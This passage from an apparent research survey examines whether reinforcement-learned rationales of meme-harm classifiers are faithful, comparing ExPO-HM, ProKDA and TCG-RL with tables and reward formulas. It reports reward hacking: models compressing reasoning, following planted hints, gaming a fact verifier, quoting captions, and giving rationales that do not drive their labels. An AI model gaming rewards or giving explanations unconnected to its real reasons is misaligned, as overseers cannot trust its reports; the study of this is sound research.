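| The skunk is spraying three children | Harmful | 2 | +0.58 |
| This is a friendly joke about an animal | Harmless | 1 | −1.73 |

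Training reinforces the first three rationales equally, although the second describes a shortcut and the third describes something not in the picture. If the fourth label had also been correct, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this meme. Once a model reliably labels a meme correctly, a reward for labels alone cannot improve its rationale for that meme.

Over many samples, training favours rationales that correct labels tend to follow. Let $q(e) = \pi_\theta(d^* \mid e, x)$ be the probability of the correct label $d^*$ after rationale $e$. Leaving aside the format reward and the division by the standard deviation, the average push on the rationale is

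$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\big[q(e)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x)\big].$$

If the label does not depend on the rationale, $q(e)$ is the same for every rationale and this average is zero. The rationales can still drift because of sampling noise and because the same weights produce both the rationale and the label. If the label depends on the rationale, training favours any wording that leads to the correct label, true or not. For example, "This meme is harmful" may work just as well as a real argument.

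### The cost of explaining first

After supervised training, models usually label memes less accurately if they explain first. The table shows macro-F1 from two studies of the same Qwen2.5-VL models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The middle column is from Mei and colleagues, who trained models on labels alone and then prompted them either to answer directly or to explain first. The last column is from *Learn Before You Judge*, which compares models trained to give only a label with models trained to explain before labeling.

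| Model and dataset | Trained on labels: answering directly → explaining first | Trained to answer directly → trained to explain first |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, Hateful Memes | 71.9 → 62.3 | 71.1 → 65.2 |
| 3B, MAMI | 77.9 → 69.2 | 77.0 → 68.6 |
| 3B, PrideMM | 74.3 → 63.2 | 74.4 → 66.8 |
| 7B, Hateful Memes | 75.0 → 74.5 | 75.2 → 70.9 |
| 7B, MAMI | 78.1 → 72.8 | 78.4 → 74.3 |
| 7B, PrideMM | 75.6 → 68.3 | 77.7 → 76.5 |

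The score fell in all twelve comparisons. Some of the ten-point loss in the first row probably comes from a mismatch between training and prompt, since the model had learned to answer immediately and was then prompted to do something else. But Mei and colleagues also trained the model on its own rationales that had led to correct labels, and this worked less well than training on labels alone. The last column has no such mismatch, and its losses still range from 1.2 to 8.4 points.

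*Learn Before You Judge* attributes the drop in performance to interference between explaining and labeling. One simple source of interference is the loss function, which adds one term for each output token. If the explanation has 100 tokens and the label has one, the label contributes one of 101 terms, so most of the training goes into the explanation's wording.

Another possible cause of the lost accuracy bears directly on faithfulness. A language model wrote the training explanations with access to the correct labels, so the label is easy to infer from the explanation during training. At test time, the trained model has to rely on its own explanation, and a mistake in it can lead to a wrong label. If so, some of the accuracy was lost because the label depends on the explanation. One way to test this is to give the trained model a different explanation for the same meme and check whether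 its label changes.

Explaining first can help or hurt models not trained on memes. It raised the untrained 7B model's score from 59.8 to 65.9 on Hateful Memes but lowered it from 65.2 to 59.4 on PrideMM.

### Teaching the two tasks in separate stages

ProKDA, the method in *Learn Before You Judge*, splits training into three stages to address the interference. In the first, the model learns to write the background knowledge that other models have assembled about each meme from Wikipedia and the meme itself. In the second, it learns to output only the label. In the third, it is trained on memes for which its predictions are uncertain, and learns to prefer the correct label to the opposite one. The table shows accuracy on Hateful Memes.

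| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Explanations and labels together | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Background knowledge, then labels | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| Background knowledge, then labels, then unsure cases | 80.2% | 83.5% |

The explanations in the second and third rows come from the same background knowledge. Teaching the 7B model the explanations first, instead of together with the labels, gave almost ten points higher accuracy. The two stages are not fully separate, because the text for the first stage also includes the correct label and the group under attack. The staged model also goes through two rounds of training and answers directly at test time, so the gain may come partly from these differences.

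The first stage raised the human soundness rating of the 7B model's explanations from 2.14 to 3.51 out of 5, and the later stages added little. Learning about memes seems to help with both classifying and explaining them, which is evidence against a general trade-off between label accuracy and plausible explanations.

But ProKDA gives up the main advantage of explaining first. Its second and third stages train the model to give the label without a rationale, so any explanation must come from a separate request and cannot have influenced that label. The same weights produce both, so the explanation may still describe the model's reasons well. The ratings don't measure whether it does, because the raters compared the explanations with human-written references.

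### What GRPO changed on Hateful Memes

Mei and colleagues kept the rationale before the label and tried to improve it with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o mini rated the rationales from 0 to 10 for agreement with the human rationales in HatReD, which measures plausibility. Macro-F1 rose from 65.9 for the untrained 7B model to 74.5 for the one trained with GRPO, while the rationale score rose only from 5.0 to 5.2. At first sight, GRPO improved the labels much more than the reasoning.

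Most of the gain in F1 came before GRPO, however. The researchers first gave the model a supervised warm-up on attack types and targeted groups, after which it scored 72.5 for F1 and 4.9 for judged reasoning. GRPO then added 2.0 points of F1 and 0.3 points of judged reasoning, but the model's F1 on identifying the target fell from 67.7 to 64.5. The model's final F1 on harmful versus harmless was still slightly below the 75.0 of a model trained on labels to answer directly. GRPO did not improve either labels or reasoning very much, so this run is weak evidence that reinforcement learning improves labels at the expense of reasons.

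The rationales were also very short. In the harmful-or-harmless task, the GRPO model's responses averaged 28 tokens, about the length of one sentence.

### Rewarding decisive rationales

ExPO-HM, the method that Mei and colleagues propose, adds a reward based on how certain the model is once it has written its rationale. They call the measure conditional decision entropy:

$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_{d} \pi_\theta(d \mid e, x)\,\log \pi_\theta(d \mid e, x).$$

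With two labels and base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 when the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, and it approaches 0 as the model becomes certain. The idea is that a good rationale should leave the model with little doubt about the label. To score a whole model, the researchers sample 16 rationales for each meme and average the entropies.

When the measure is used as a reward, it also depends on whether the label is correct. An output with a correct label gets an extra 0.2 if the entropy is at most 0.1, nothing extra if it is 0.5 or more, and a proportionate amount in between. An output with a wrong label gets an extra 0.2 if the entropy is high and loses 0.05 if it is 0.1 or less.

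Suppose the model writes one of two rationales for a meme and then labels it harmful.

| Rationale | Probability of "harmful" | Entropy | Extra reward if the meme is harmful | Extra reward if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skunk turns a compliment into an insult | 0.99 | 0.08 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| The meme shows an animal and some text | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0 | +0.20 |

Unlike a reward for labels alone, this reward can score rationales differently when every sampled label is correct. If the meme is harmful, the first rationale gets a higher reward than the second, so GRPO makes the first more likely.

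ExPO-HM also includes a policy manual in its warm-up, a list that defines each type of attack and each protected group. The reinforcement learning then begins with questions about attack types and targets, and adds the harmful-or-harmless question halfway through. The next table shows the effect of adding each part in turn, using the 7B model on Hateful Memes.

| Training | Macro-F1 | Target F1 | Judged reasoning | Decision entropy |
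|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, then GRPO | 74.5 | 64.5 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| Policy manual added | 75.8 | 70.2 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| Attack types and targets first | 78.4 | 76.1 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| Entropy reward added | 81.1 | 77.2 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

Labels and judged reasoning improved at every step. The final ExPO-HM model explains first and still scores higher than the direct model (75.0) and the best earlier direct detector (80.2). The first comparison favours ExPO-HM because the direct model did not have the policy manual. ProKDA later reached a macro-F1 of 83.4 with the same 7B model while answering directly, so high accuracy does not require explaining first.

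Two warm-ups that produced nearly the same label scores led to different results after reinforcement learning. Before it, a model warmed up on harmful-or-harmless labels scored 74.1, and one warmed up with the policy manual scored 74.3. After identical reinforcement learning with the entropy reward, the model warmed up on labels scored 73.5 for F1 and 5.1 for judged reasoning, while the one warmed up with the policy manual scored 81.1 and 6.2. Warming up on HatReD's human rationales led to scores of 79.2 and 5.7, also below those for the policy manual.

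### Whether low entropy indicates faithfulness

Mei and colleagues present decision entropy as a proxy for the quality of reasoning. It has some support, since it correlated at −0.78 with the judged score across 60 training runs. But label scores predict the judged score at least as well. Among the ten explain-first systems in their main comparison, macro-F1 correlates with the judged score at 0.94 and entropy at −0.86. More accurate systems were also more certain and had better-rated rationales, so the correlation with entropy does not show that certainty adds information about the reasoning beyond what accuracy provides.

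The judged score depends partly on whether the model labels the meme correctly. HatReD contains only hateful memes, so a model that calls one harmless will usually argue for the wrong conclusion. The judge also sees the predicted label. A reworded version of its instructions caps the rating at 2 when the prediction is wrong, and this version produced almost the same scores. Suppose rationales average 7 when the model catches a hateful meme and 2 when it misses one. Catching eight more memes in every hundred would then raise the average by 0.4, which equals the whole gain from the entropy reward, even if the average within each group stayed the same. The judged memes also come from the validation set that the researchers used to choose settings and checkpoints, which may inflate ExPO-HM's scores somewhat.

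A more basic problem is that the entropy reward doesn't measure faithfulness. It depends only on the model's certainty and on whether the label is correct. A rationale that reads "This meme is harmful" can make the model almost certain of the label and receive the same reward as one that explains the insult. A rationale that has no effect on the label can also receive that reward if the model is already certain from the meme alone.

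A comparison with the uncertainty before the rationale would help with the second case. Let $H(d \mid x)$ be the entropy of the label averaged over all the rationales the model might write. The difference

$$I(d; e \mid x) = H(d \mid x) - H(d \mid e, x)$$

is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice of rationale tells us about the label. Suppose one model argues for "harmful" half the time and for "harmless" the other half, and its label follows the argument with a probability of 0.99. Another gives "harmful" a probability of 0.99 whatever it has written. Both have a decision entropy of 0.08, but the mutual information is 0.92 in the first model and 0 in the second. Mei and colleagues describe how to estimate $H(d \mid x)$ from 16 sampled answers, so the comparison would be cheap.

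Even a difference of zero would not prove that the rationale has no effect on the model's label, because all 16 rationales might support the same label. To test for an effect, a researcher would have to insert a rationale that supports the opposite label and check whether the model's label changes to match.

The trained model's errors are another reason for doubt. The reward was meant to make the model uncertain when it was wrong. On the validation memes, ExPO-HM was only slightly less certain when wrong, with an average entropy of 0.048 for wrong labels and 0.019 for correct ones. An entropy of 0.048 corresponds to a probability of about 0.99, well inside the range that the reward penalises. The model seems to have learned to be certain almost all the time.

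The calibration results fit this reading. Mei and colleagues report that the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.287 with GRPO to 0.214 with ExPO-HM. A model that was always completely certain would have a Brier score equal to its error rate, which is about 0.19 here. More accurate labels could therefore explain most of the improvement.

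Human annotators checked whether the label followed from the rationale. It did for 96% of the GRPO model's outputs and all of ExPO-HM's. A model whose labels depend on its rationales would pass this check, but so would one that chooses a label first and then generates a rationale to support it. The annotators rated the helpfulness of ExPO-HM's rationales at 2.2 out of 4, compared with 1.6 for GRPO's. A score of 2 means a moderator could use the rationale only after major edits.

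A correct label can come with an odd reason. In one published example, a meme shows dogs and calls them "a group of men". ExPO-HM correctly flagged it as hateful, and its rationale described the comparison as dehumanising. The rationale also described using a dog as "speciesism", a prejudice against animals, which the policy manual does not cover. Neither reward discourages such an addition as long as the label is right.

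### Reasoning that gets shorter as rewards rise

Prompting a model to reason can make its labels more accurate but its explanations less similar to the reference explanations. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* tested nine models that had not been trained on the task, with and without a prompt to reason step by step, on Hateful Memes and ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes labelled for propaganda. BERTScore measures how close an explanation is in meaning to the reference.

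| Average change with reasoning prompts | Hateful Memes | ArMeme |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, points | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| BERTScore, points | −5.9 | −2.7 |

On Hateful Memes, the F1 score rose for seven of the nine models, but similarity fell for all nine. The paper calls this a trade-off between classification and explanation. It also suggests that the drop in similarity may be harmless, because reasoning models drift from the concise style of the references. A longer explanation can make the same point and still get a lower similarity score, so these results provide little evidence about faithfulness.

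The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with GRPO. The model outputs private reasoning first, then the label, then an explanation for readers. The reward gives a weight of 0.35 each to the label and the format, 0.12 to the explanation's similarity to a reference, and 0.08 to the explanation's length. These four terms do not score the content of the reasoning, and the explanation cannot influence the label because it comes afterward.

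On ArMeme, the outputs became much shorter during training while the reward kept rising, because the model learned to compress its private reasoning or leave it out. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. However, the model may have cut only padding. In either case, the reward did not encourage the model to keep reasoning it didn't need to score well.

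They responded with a fifth term, weighted 0.10, which gives full credit to private reasoning above a minimum length $L_{\min} = 150$. For shorter reasoning of length $L$, the credit is

$$R_{\text{think}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(L - L_{\min})^2}{2 \cdot 50^2}\right),$$

which is 0.61 at a length of 100 and 0.01 for empty reasoning. This kept the reasoning from collapsing, but it made little difference to the results. Accuracy on Hateful Memes rose from 81.2% to 82.0%, about one standard error for a test set of 2,000 memes, and BERTScore stayed at 0.78. On ArMeme, macro-F1 rose from 57.7 to 59.7, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.6%. A length requirement can also be met with filler, and the experiment did not test whether the longer reasoning affected the labels.

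The same study shows why a reward for decisiveness needs correct labels. In a further stage, the researchers used unlabelled memes and rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. On Hateful Memes, the share of hateful memes it caught fell from 72.9% to 64.4%, because the model moved towards the more common answer, "not hateful".

### General models trained on correct answers

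Research on other visual tasks shows more directly what happens to reasoning during this kind of training. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on questions about counting and spatial relations. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone. Another language model checked whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. Zhao and colleagues call this match faithfulness, but make clear that it is only consistency between the reasoning and the answer.

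Accuracy rose during training, while the share of responses with correct and consistent reasoning generally fell. Observing this within one training run is stronger evidence that the two can move in opposite directions than a comparison between different systems. However, results varied so much between random seeds that the seed sometimes mattered more than the training data. The researchers call the pattern a trade-off, but a trade-off in the stricter sense would require showing that better consistency lowers accuracy when all else is equal.

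Entropy over the answer choices also fell steadily throughout training, while the reasoning became less consistent. This is the opposite of what one would expect if certainty were a sign of good reasoning. Mei and colleagues added correctness to their entropy reward and found very consistent rationales, so their model may behave differently, but low entropy alone is clearly not enough to ensure consistent reasoning.

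Zhao and colleagues also tested five existing models with their reasoning suppressed. One of them, Video-R1, scored 72.7% with reasoning and 73.0% without it on CV-Bench, a set of visual questions. Reasoning made the model no more accurate but far more certain, lowering the entropy of its answers from 4.13 to 0.15. Some of that drop may come from less uncertainty about how to format the answer, because the entropy is calculated over the whole vocabulary.

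In another test, the model's reasoning began with a false statement, and the model continued from there. Many answers were correct even though the reasoning had reached a different conclusion. The models that best withstood the misleading text were also the most inconsistent. This makes sense because a model can stay accurate by ignoring a false rationale, although it could be both accurate and consistent by openly correcting the mistake. Closed models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro had much more consistent reasoning than the open ones, so the inconsistency is not inevitable.

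The researchers then gave credit only when an answer was correct and the reasoning supported it, which kept the two consistent. But when they combined this reward with training examples that included true and false hints, the model learned to follow the hints. Following a true caption easily produced a correct answer and consistent reasoning, so it earned the full reward. A meme classifier could earn the reward just as easily by stating the label in its rationale and then repeating it as its answer.

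### Rewarding the influence of the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether reasoning affects the answer and then trained models on that measure. They cut off the reasoning after each token and calculated the probability of the model's final answer. With $p_k$ for the probability after $k$ of the $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

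$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the final answer and anything else. If the model was already certain before it began to reason, the score is close to zero.

The next table applies the measure to three imaginary rationales for a meme, cut at four points instead of after every token.

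| Rationale | Probability of the final label after each quarter | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| Model certain from the start | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0 |
| Argument that builds up | 0.50, 0.50, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Filler, with the label stated at the end | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.98 | 0.13 |

The measure correctly scores the first rationale zero but ranks the filler above the argument. Yu and colleagues' second measure, sufficiency, addresses part of this problem. They delete the stated answer from the reasoning and ask a separate model for the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers match.

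Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of text puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with changes in causal importance (0.17) but did correlate with changes in sufficiency (0.57).

Reasoning seems to stay influential when the model needs it to get the answer, which may explain why it often had so little influence. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, the model trained to reason was about five points less accurate on average than the one that answered directly, but it was 18 points more accurate on the other puzzles.

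Meme classification looks more like the first group. Mei and colleagues' 7B model scored 74.5 when trained with GRPO to explain before answering, and 75.0 when trained with supervised learning to answer directly. The different training methods make this only an analogy, but the result gives some reason to expect that rewarding labels alone will produce meme rationales with little influence on the label.

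Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight puzzles where both measures were near zero, they first trained the model on a few worked solutions from a stronger model, without the final answers. With 64 solutions, causal importance reached about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without them. Larger sets of solutions also improved accuracy. The other remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward:

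$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR},$$

where SR is the sufficiency score. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the reward for answers alone. This is good evidence that influence on the answer and accuracy need not trade off, at least on text puzzles with a small model.

If the method were applied to memes, a sufficiency test with only two labels would be weak because the separate model could often guess the answer. Words such as "derogatory" would also reveal the answer after the word "harmful" was deleted. Asking for the target and the type of attack would make guessing harder. Causal importance needs no such change, but the filler example shows that a model could raise its score by delaying the verdict, so researchers would also have to check that changing a relevant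 fact in the rationale changes the label.

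## Rewarding rationales for facts the image supports

Training can also reward a rationale for stating facts that the image supports. Wang and colleagues, who found that more accurate systems often give poorly grounded rationales, built this kind of reward into TCG-RL (Tool-Contrastive Grounding Reinforcement Learning). The method raised the share of supported facts to between 94.5% and 97.8% on four meme datasets, with little or no loss of label accuracy. This is good evidence that a system need not trade accuracy for measured grounding. However, the real gain in grounding is probably smaller than the measured gain, and Wang and colleagues did not test faithfulness.

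### How the reward works

TCG-RL trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, sampling eight outputs for each meme. In each output, the model may crop, resize or rotate the image before it gives a rationale and a label. The reward draws on the visual evidence score, here $V$, which is the share of a rationale's factual statements that the verifier accepts. The total reward for an output $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{label}} + \lambda_3 F(\tau) + \lambda_4 C(\tau).$$

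The first two terms reward the required format and a correct label, $F$ is a grounding reward, and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The last term, $C$, compares the rationale with a reference. Before training, the original model wrote a reference rationale for each meme without using any image tools, and its score, $V_{\text{ref}}$, stayed fixed from then on. With a small tolerance $\epsilon$,

$$C(\tau) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } V(\tau) - V_{\text{ref}} > \epsilon,\\ -1 & \text{if } V(\tau) - V_{\text{ref}} < -\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

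For the meme with a skunk near two children, the reference rationale might describe a black-and-white skunk spraying three children. Three of its five statements are true, so $V_{\text{ref}} = 0.6$. During training, the model crops the picture around the children and counts them correctly, but its rationale still includes the false claim that the skunk is spraying them. Four of the five statements are now true, so $V = 0.8$ and $C = +1$.

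Wang and colleagues do not give the weights or the tolerance. Suppose the format and contrast terms each have a weight of 0.5, the label and grounding terms each have a weight of 1, $F$ equals $V$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. If the label is correct, the total reward is $0.5 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.8$. The table compares this output with four others for the same meme.

| Statements in the rationale | Label | $V$ | $C$ | Total reward |
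|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, of which four are true | Correct | 0.8 | +1 | 2.8 |
| Five, of which three are true | Correct | 0.6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Five, of which two are true | Correct | 0.4 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Five, of which four are true | Wrong | 0.8 | +1 | 1.8 |
| One true statement, quoting the caption | Correct | 1.0 | +1 | 3.0 |

The last output earns the highest reward even though it describes nothing in the picture. With these weights, a well-grounded rationale with the wrong label also earns more than a poorly grounded one with the right label (1.8 against 1.4). If the weights are badly chosen, training with this kind of reward could therefore improve grounding but lower label accuracy.

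Wang and colleagues intend the contrast to reward the model for using image tools only when they help. But the printed formula does not depend on whether the model used a tool, so an output that beats the reference without using one also gets +1.

The reference also matters less than the method's name suggests. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the eight outputs for a meme, and all eight share one reference. If the contrast were $V - V_{\text{ref}}$, the reference would cancel out. It affects training only by setting where the reward jumps from −1 to 0 and from 0 to +1. Once all eight outputs clearly beat the reference, they all get the same bonus, so the contrast no longer affects training on that meme.

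### Accuracy as the pressure for grounding grows

Wang and colleagues compared TCG-RL with direct reasoning by the untrained model, ordinary GRPO, Thyme and a version of TCG-RL without the contrast. Each cell gives accuracy, then visual evidence, in percent.

| Training | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct reasoning) | 66.4, 73.3 | 56.9, 76.4 | 71.4, 81.4 | 60.2, 75.7 |
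| GRPO | 74.0, 71.2 | 61.4, 74.8 | 76.6, 79.9 | 69.6, 75.6 |
| Thyme | 78.9, 71.4 | 65.1, 76.2 | 78.3, 80.7 | 74.6, 77.5 |
| TCG-RL without the contrast | 74.8, 81.9 | 64.5, 88.1 | 78.2, 90.0 | 71.8, 86.7 |
| TCG-RL | 78.0, 94.5 | 65.3, 97.0 | 77.3, 97.8 | 76.8, 95.8 |

Ordinary GRPO, which trains the model for correct labels, raised accuracy by 4.5 to 9.4 points over direct reasoning. The visual evidence score fell in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.1 points, though these falls are small enough to be noise. The model's descriptions remained about as unreliable as before.

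With the grounding reward but no contrast, visual evidence was 10.1 to 13.3 points higher than with GRPO, and accuracy was 0.8 to 3.1 points higher. The contrast added another 7.8 to 12.6 points of visual evidence. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on Harm-C, 0.8 on Harm-P and 5.0 on PrideMM. It fell by 0.9 points on MAMI (nine of the 1,000 test memes), which is within sampling error.

Accuracy mostly rose as the pressure for grounding increased, which suggests that the two goals did not trade off over this range. Better descriptions may have helped the model choose labels. The grounding reward, like the entropy reward in ExPO-HM, also gives GRPO a training signal when all eight labels are correct, and this may have raised accuracy too. The study did not test either explanation.

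Two classifiers can be almost equally accurate even when one gives much better grounded rationales. On Harm-C, Thyme was 78.9% accurate and TCG-RL 78.0%, a difference of about three memes out of 354. But 71.4% of the facts in Thyme's rationales passed the check, compared with 94.5% for TCG-RL.

### Whether the runs differ only in their rewards

The cleanest comparison in the study is between TCG-RL with and without the contrast, because the two versions appear to be otherwise identical. But it does not show that contrasting rationales with and without tools caused the improvement, because the contrast also increases the total weight on grounding. A larger $\lambda_3$ might have worked equally well. Wang and colleagues did not report such a run, or how often the trained model used its tools.

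The comparison with GRPO is less certain. The appendices describe TCG-RL's data, settings and reference scores in detail but contain almost nothing about the ordinary GRPO run. They do not state whether that model could use image tools or had the same supervised training beforehand. Some of the 10 to 13 point difference in visual evidence may therefore come from something other than the grounding reward.

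Thyme differs in more ways. Its reward covers format, correct labels and consistent reasoning, and the researchers mostly kept its original settings. TCG-RL uses Thyme's code but limits each response to 512 tokens. If Thyme's limit was higher, TCG-RL may have had fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

### Training on the test

The reward and the evaluation use the same procedure for extracting and checking facts, apparently with the same verifier. Training can therefore raise the score either by making the model describe images more accurately or by teaching it which statements the verifier tends to accept.

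If the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of true statements, rationales containing only true statements would score 95% on average. TCG-RL scored above 95% on three of the four datasets, which is a reason to suspect that the model has partly learned to favour statements the verifier is more likely to accept. The other explanation is that the verifier almost never rejects a true statement.

Automatic checks of text make this kind of mistake. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims from language models' answers. Among the claims on which the two agreed, the automatic checker was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Wang and colleagues report no human check of their verifier.

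Rewarding visual evidence can increase reward hacking if the evidence is poorly checked. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. A stronger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each output exploited the reward without doing the task properly. Adding a reward for visual evidence, checked only by keywords, raised the rate of such outputs from 25.5% to 27.7% in the smallest model and from 11.9% to 14.1% in the largest. A model could pass the keyword check by mentioning objects without describing the image correctly.

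On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a vision-language model check the evidence instead, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This favours TCG-RL, which also uses a vision-language model as its verifier, but the two experiments differ in task as well as verifier. In the chart experiment, Qwen3-VL-235B both gave the reward and judged the results, a weakness shared by the TCG-RL evaluation.

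Using different models for training and testing helps somewhat. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when rewarding a text model for factual claims. They raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 68.1% across six benchmarks. They describe the change of models as only partial evidence against overfitting, because the training reward and the test used the same scoring method.

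Amatya and colleagues later retrained Chen and colleagues' method and four others, and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model on a common benchmark. Their run of Chen and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original training, so it does not refute the published result. But the study shows why a large gain on a researcher's own metric needs an independent test. Such a test of TCG-RL could rescore the existing rationales with a verifier from another company and have people check a sample.

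### Fewer statements, or easier ones

The visual evidence score has a second problem, which would remain even with a perfect verifier, because it does not count what a rationale leaves out. Suppose a model makes ten statements about each meme. Four are easy, such as what the caption says, and are right 95% of the time. Six concern details of the picture and are right 55% of the time. The average score is 71%. If the model drops the six difficult statements, its score rises to 95%, although it has not become better at describing anything. These two scores are close to those of GRPO and TCG-RL on Harm-C.

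In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that caption length had a large effect on one model, InstructBLIP. When they prompted it for short captions, 2% to 5% of the objects it named were not in the image, compared with 26% to 27% in long captions. Another model, mPLUG-Owl, made nearly as many errors in short captions as in long ones, so shorter captions do not always reduce errors.

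A model can learn this shortcut through reinforcement learning. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a text model learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief answers. When it was rewarded for making as many claims as the original model, its answers returned to their earlier length but became much less factually accurate. Among the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, the one with the highest share of supported claims in biographies produced an average of only 0.6 claims per answer, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model.

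How answers with no claims are scored can also change a result greatly. Amatya and colleagues scored these answers as zero, and leaving them out raised the same method's score on another set of questions from 0.101 to 0.781. The visual evidence formula divides by the number of statements, so it gives no score to a rationale with none. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they handled such cases.

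A reward for supported facts does not always lead to shorter answers. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the share of supported claims, the average number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. But a judge preferred the new answers over the original model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some of the facts had little to do with the question. A meme classifier could similarly describe the background, clothes and colours correctly while saying little about the insult.

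Wang and colleagues describe TCG-RL's rationales as more concise but report neither their length nor the number of statements they contain. Their two published examples suggest that the model relies heavily on captions. In one, the bleach meme, Thyme had mistaken the bottle for cough drops and labelled the meme harmless. TCG-RL labelled it harmful, but its rationale quotes the captions and refers to the bleach only as "a product".

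The other meme jokes that suicide prevents death from COVID. TCG-RL cropped the image to its caption and quoted the text, and its rationale got a perfect visual evidence score, compared with 0.867 for Thyme's. The rationale's stated objection is that the caption mocks a serious health issue and could hurt people affected by COVID, with no explanation that the joke is about suicide. The label is correct and the quotation is accurate, but a moderator would learn little about the main harm.

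A rationale can safely score well on many such measures by quoting. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) notes that faithfulness metrics for summaries favour text copied from the source, and that trivially true claims inflate factuality scores. Quoting a meme's caption is often useful, but it can also hide a failure to understand the picture.

The safety attribution score is a partial check because it measures whether a rationale attributes the harm to the right target, type or stance. An empty description should not improve the score.

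| Safety attribution score | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | 80.7 | 76.6 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 72.4 |
| TCG-RL without the contrast | 82.0 | 75.3 | 87.4 | 75.0 |
| TCG-RL | 82.7 | 76.8 | 86.0 | 78.5 |

TCG-RL scored higher than GRPO on all four datasets, so its rationales do not seem to have become empty. But the improvement was much smaller than for visual evidence. On Harm-C, the share of unsupported facts fell by about four fifths, from 28.8% to 5.5%, while the attribution error fell by only about a ninth, from 19.4% to 17.3%. On Harm-P, TCG-RL and direct reasoning had nearly the same attribution score. The largest improvement was on MAMI, and all of it came before the contrast was added.

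This check has two weaknesses. It scores only rationales without visual errors, and TCG-RL produces many more of those than GRPO, so the two methods are scored on different sets of memes. The grounding reward $F$ may also include judgments about attribution, since the paper notes that the contrast leaves them out. If so, training partly targets the attribution score too.

Adding coverage to the reward would discourage omissions. Nguyen and colleagues rewarded captions with an F1 score that combines precision, the share of named objects that are in the image, with coverage, the share of objects in the image that the caption names. If an image contains a skunk and two other objects, a caption that names only the skunk has a precision of 1, a coverage of 1/3 and a reward of 0.5. A caption that names all three and invents a fourth gets a reward of 0.86. With this reward, InstructBLIP's share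 of invented objects fell from 25.8% to 6.8%, while coverage fell only from 71.3% to 70.2%.

But a good rationale for a meme should not list every object in it. Developers would need annotations of the facts that matter to the harm, such as the bleach or the reference to suicide, and could then reward a rationale for including those facts.

### True facts that did not affect the label

A rationale can mention every important fact and still be unfaithful. If a classifier flags the skunk meme only because of the word "smell", the grounding reward would make its rationale more accurate about the skunk and more convincing to a moderator, but the classifier would still rely only on that word. None of the experiments with TCG-RL removed or altered the evidence to see whether the label changed.

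Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did run such a test in *CodeV*, a study of visual search, after rewarding a model for using relevant evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find small objects in large images by writing code that crops the images. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether a judge thought each crop contained useful evidence. The judge saw the question and the crop but not the model's reasoning, so the model could not earn the judge's part of the reward by describing a bad crop persuasively.

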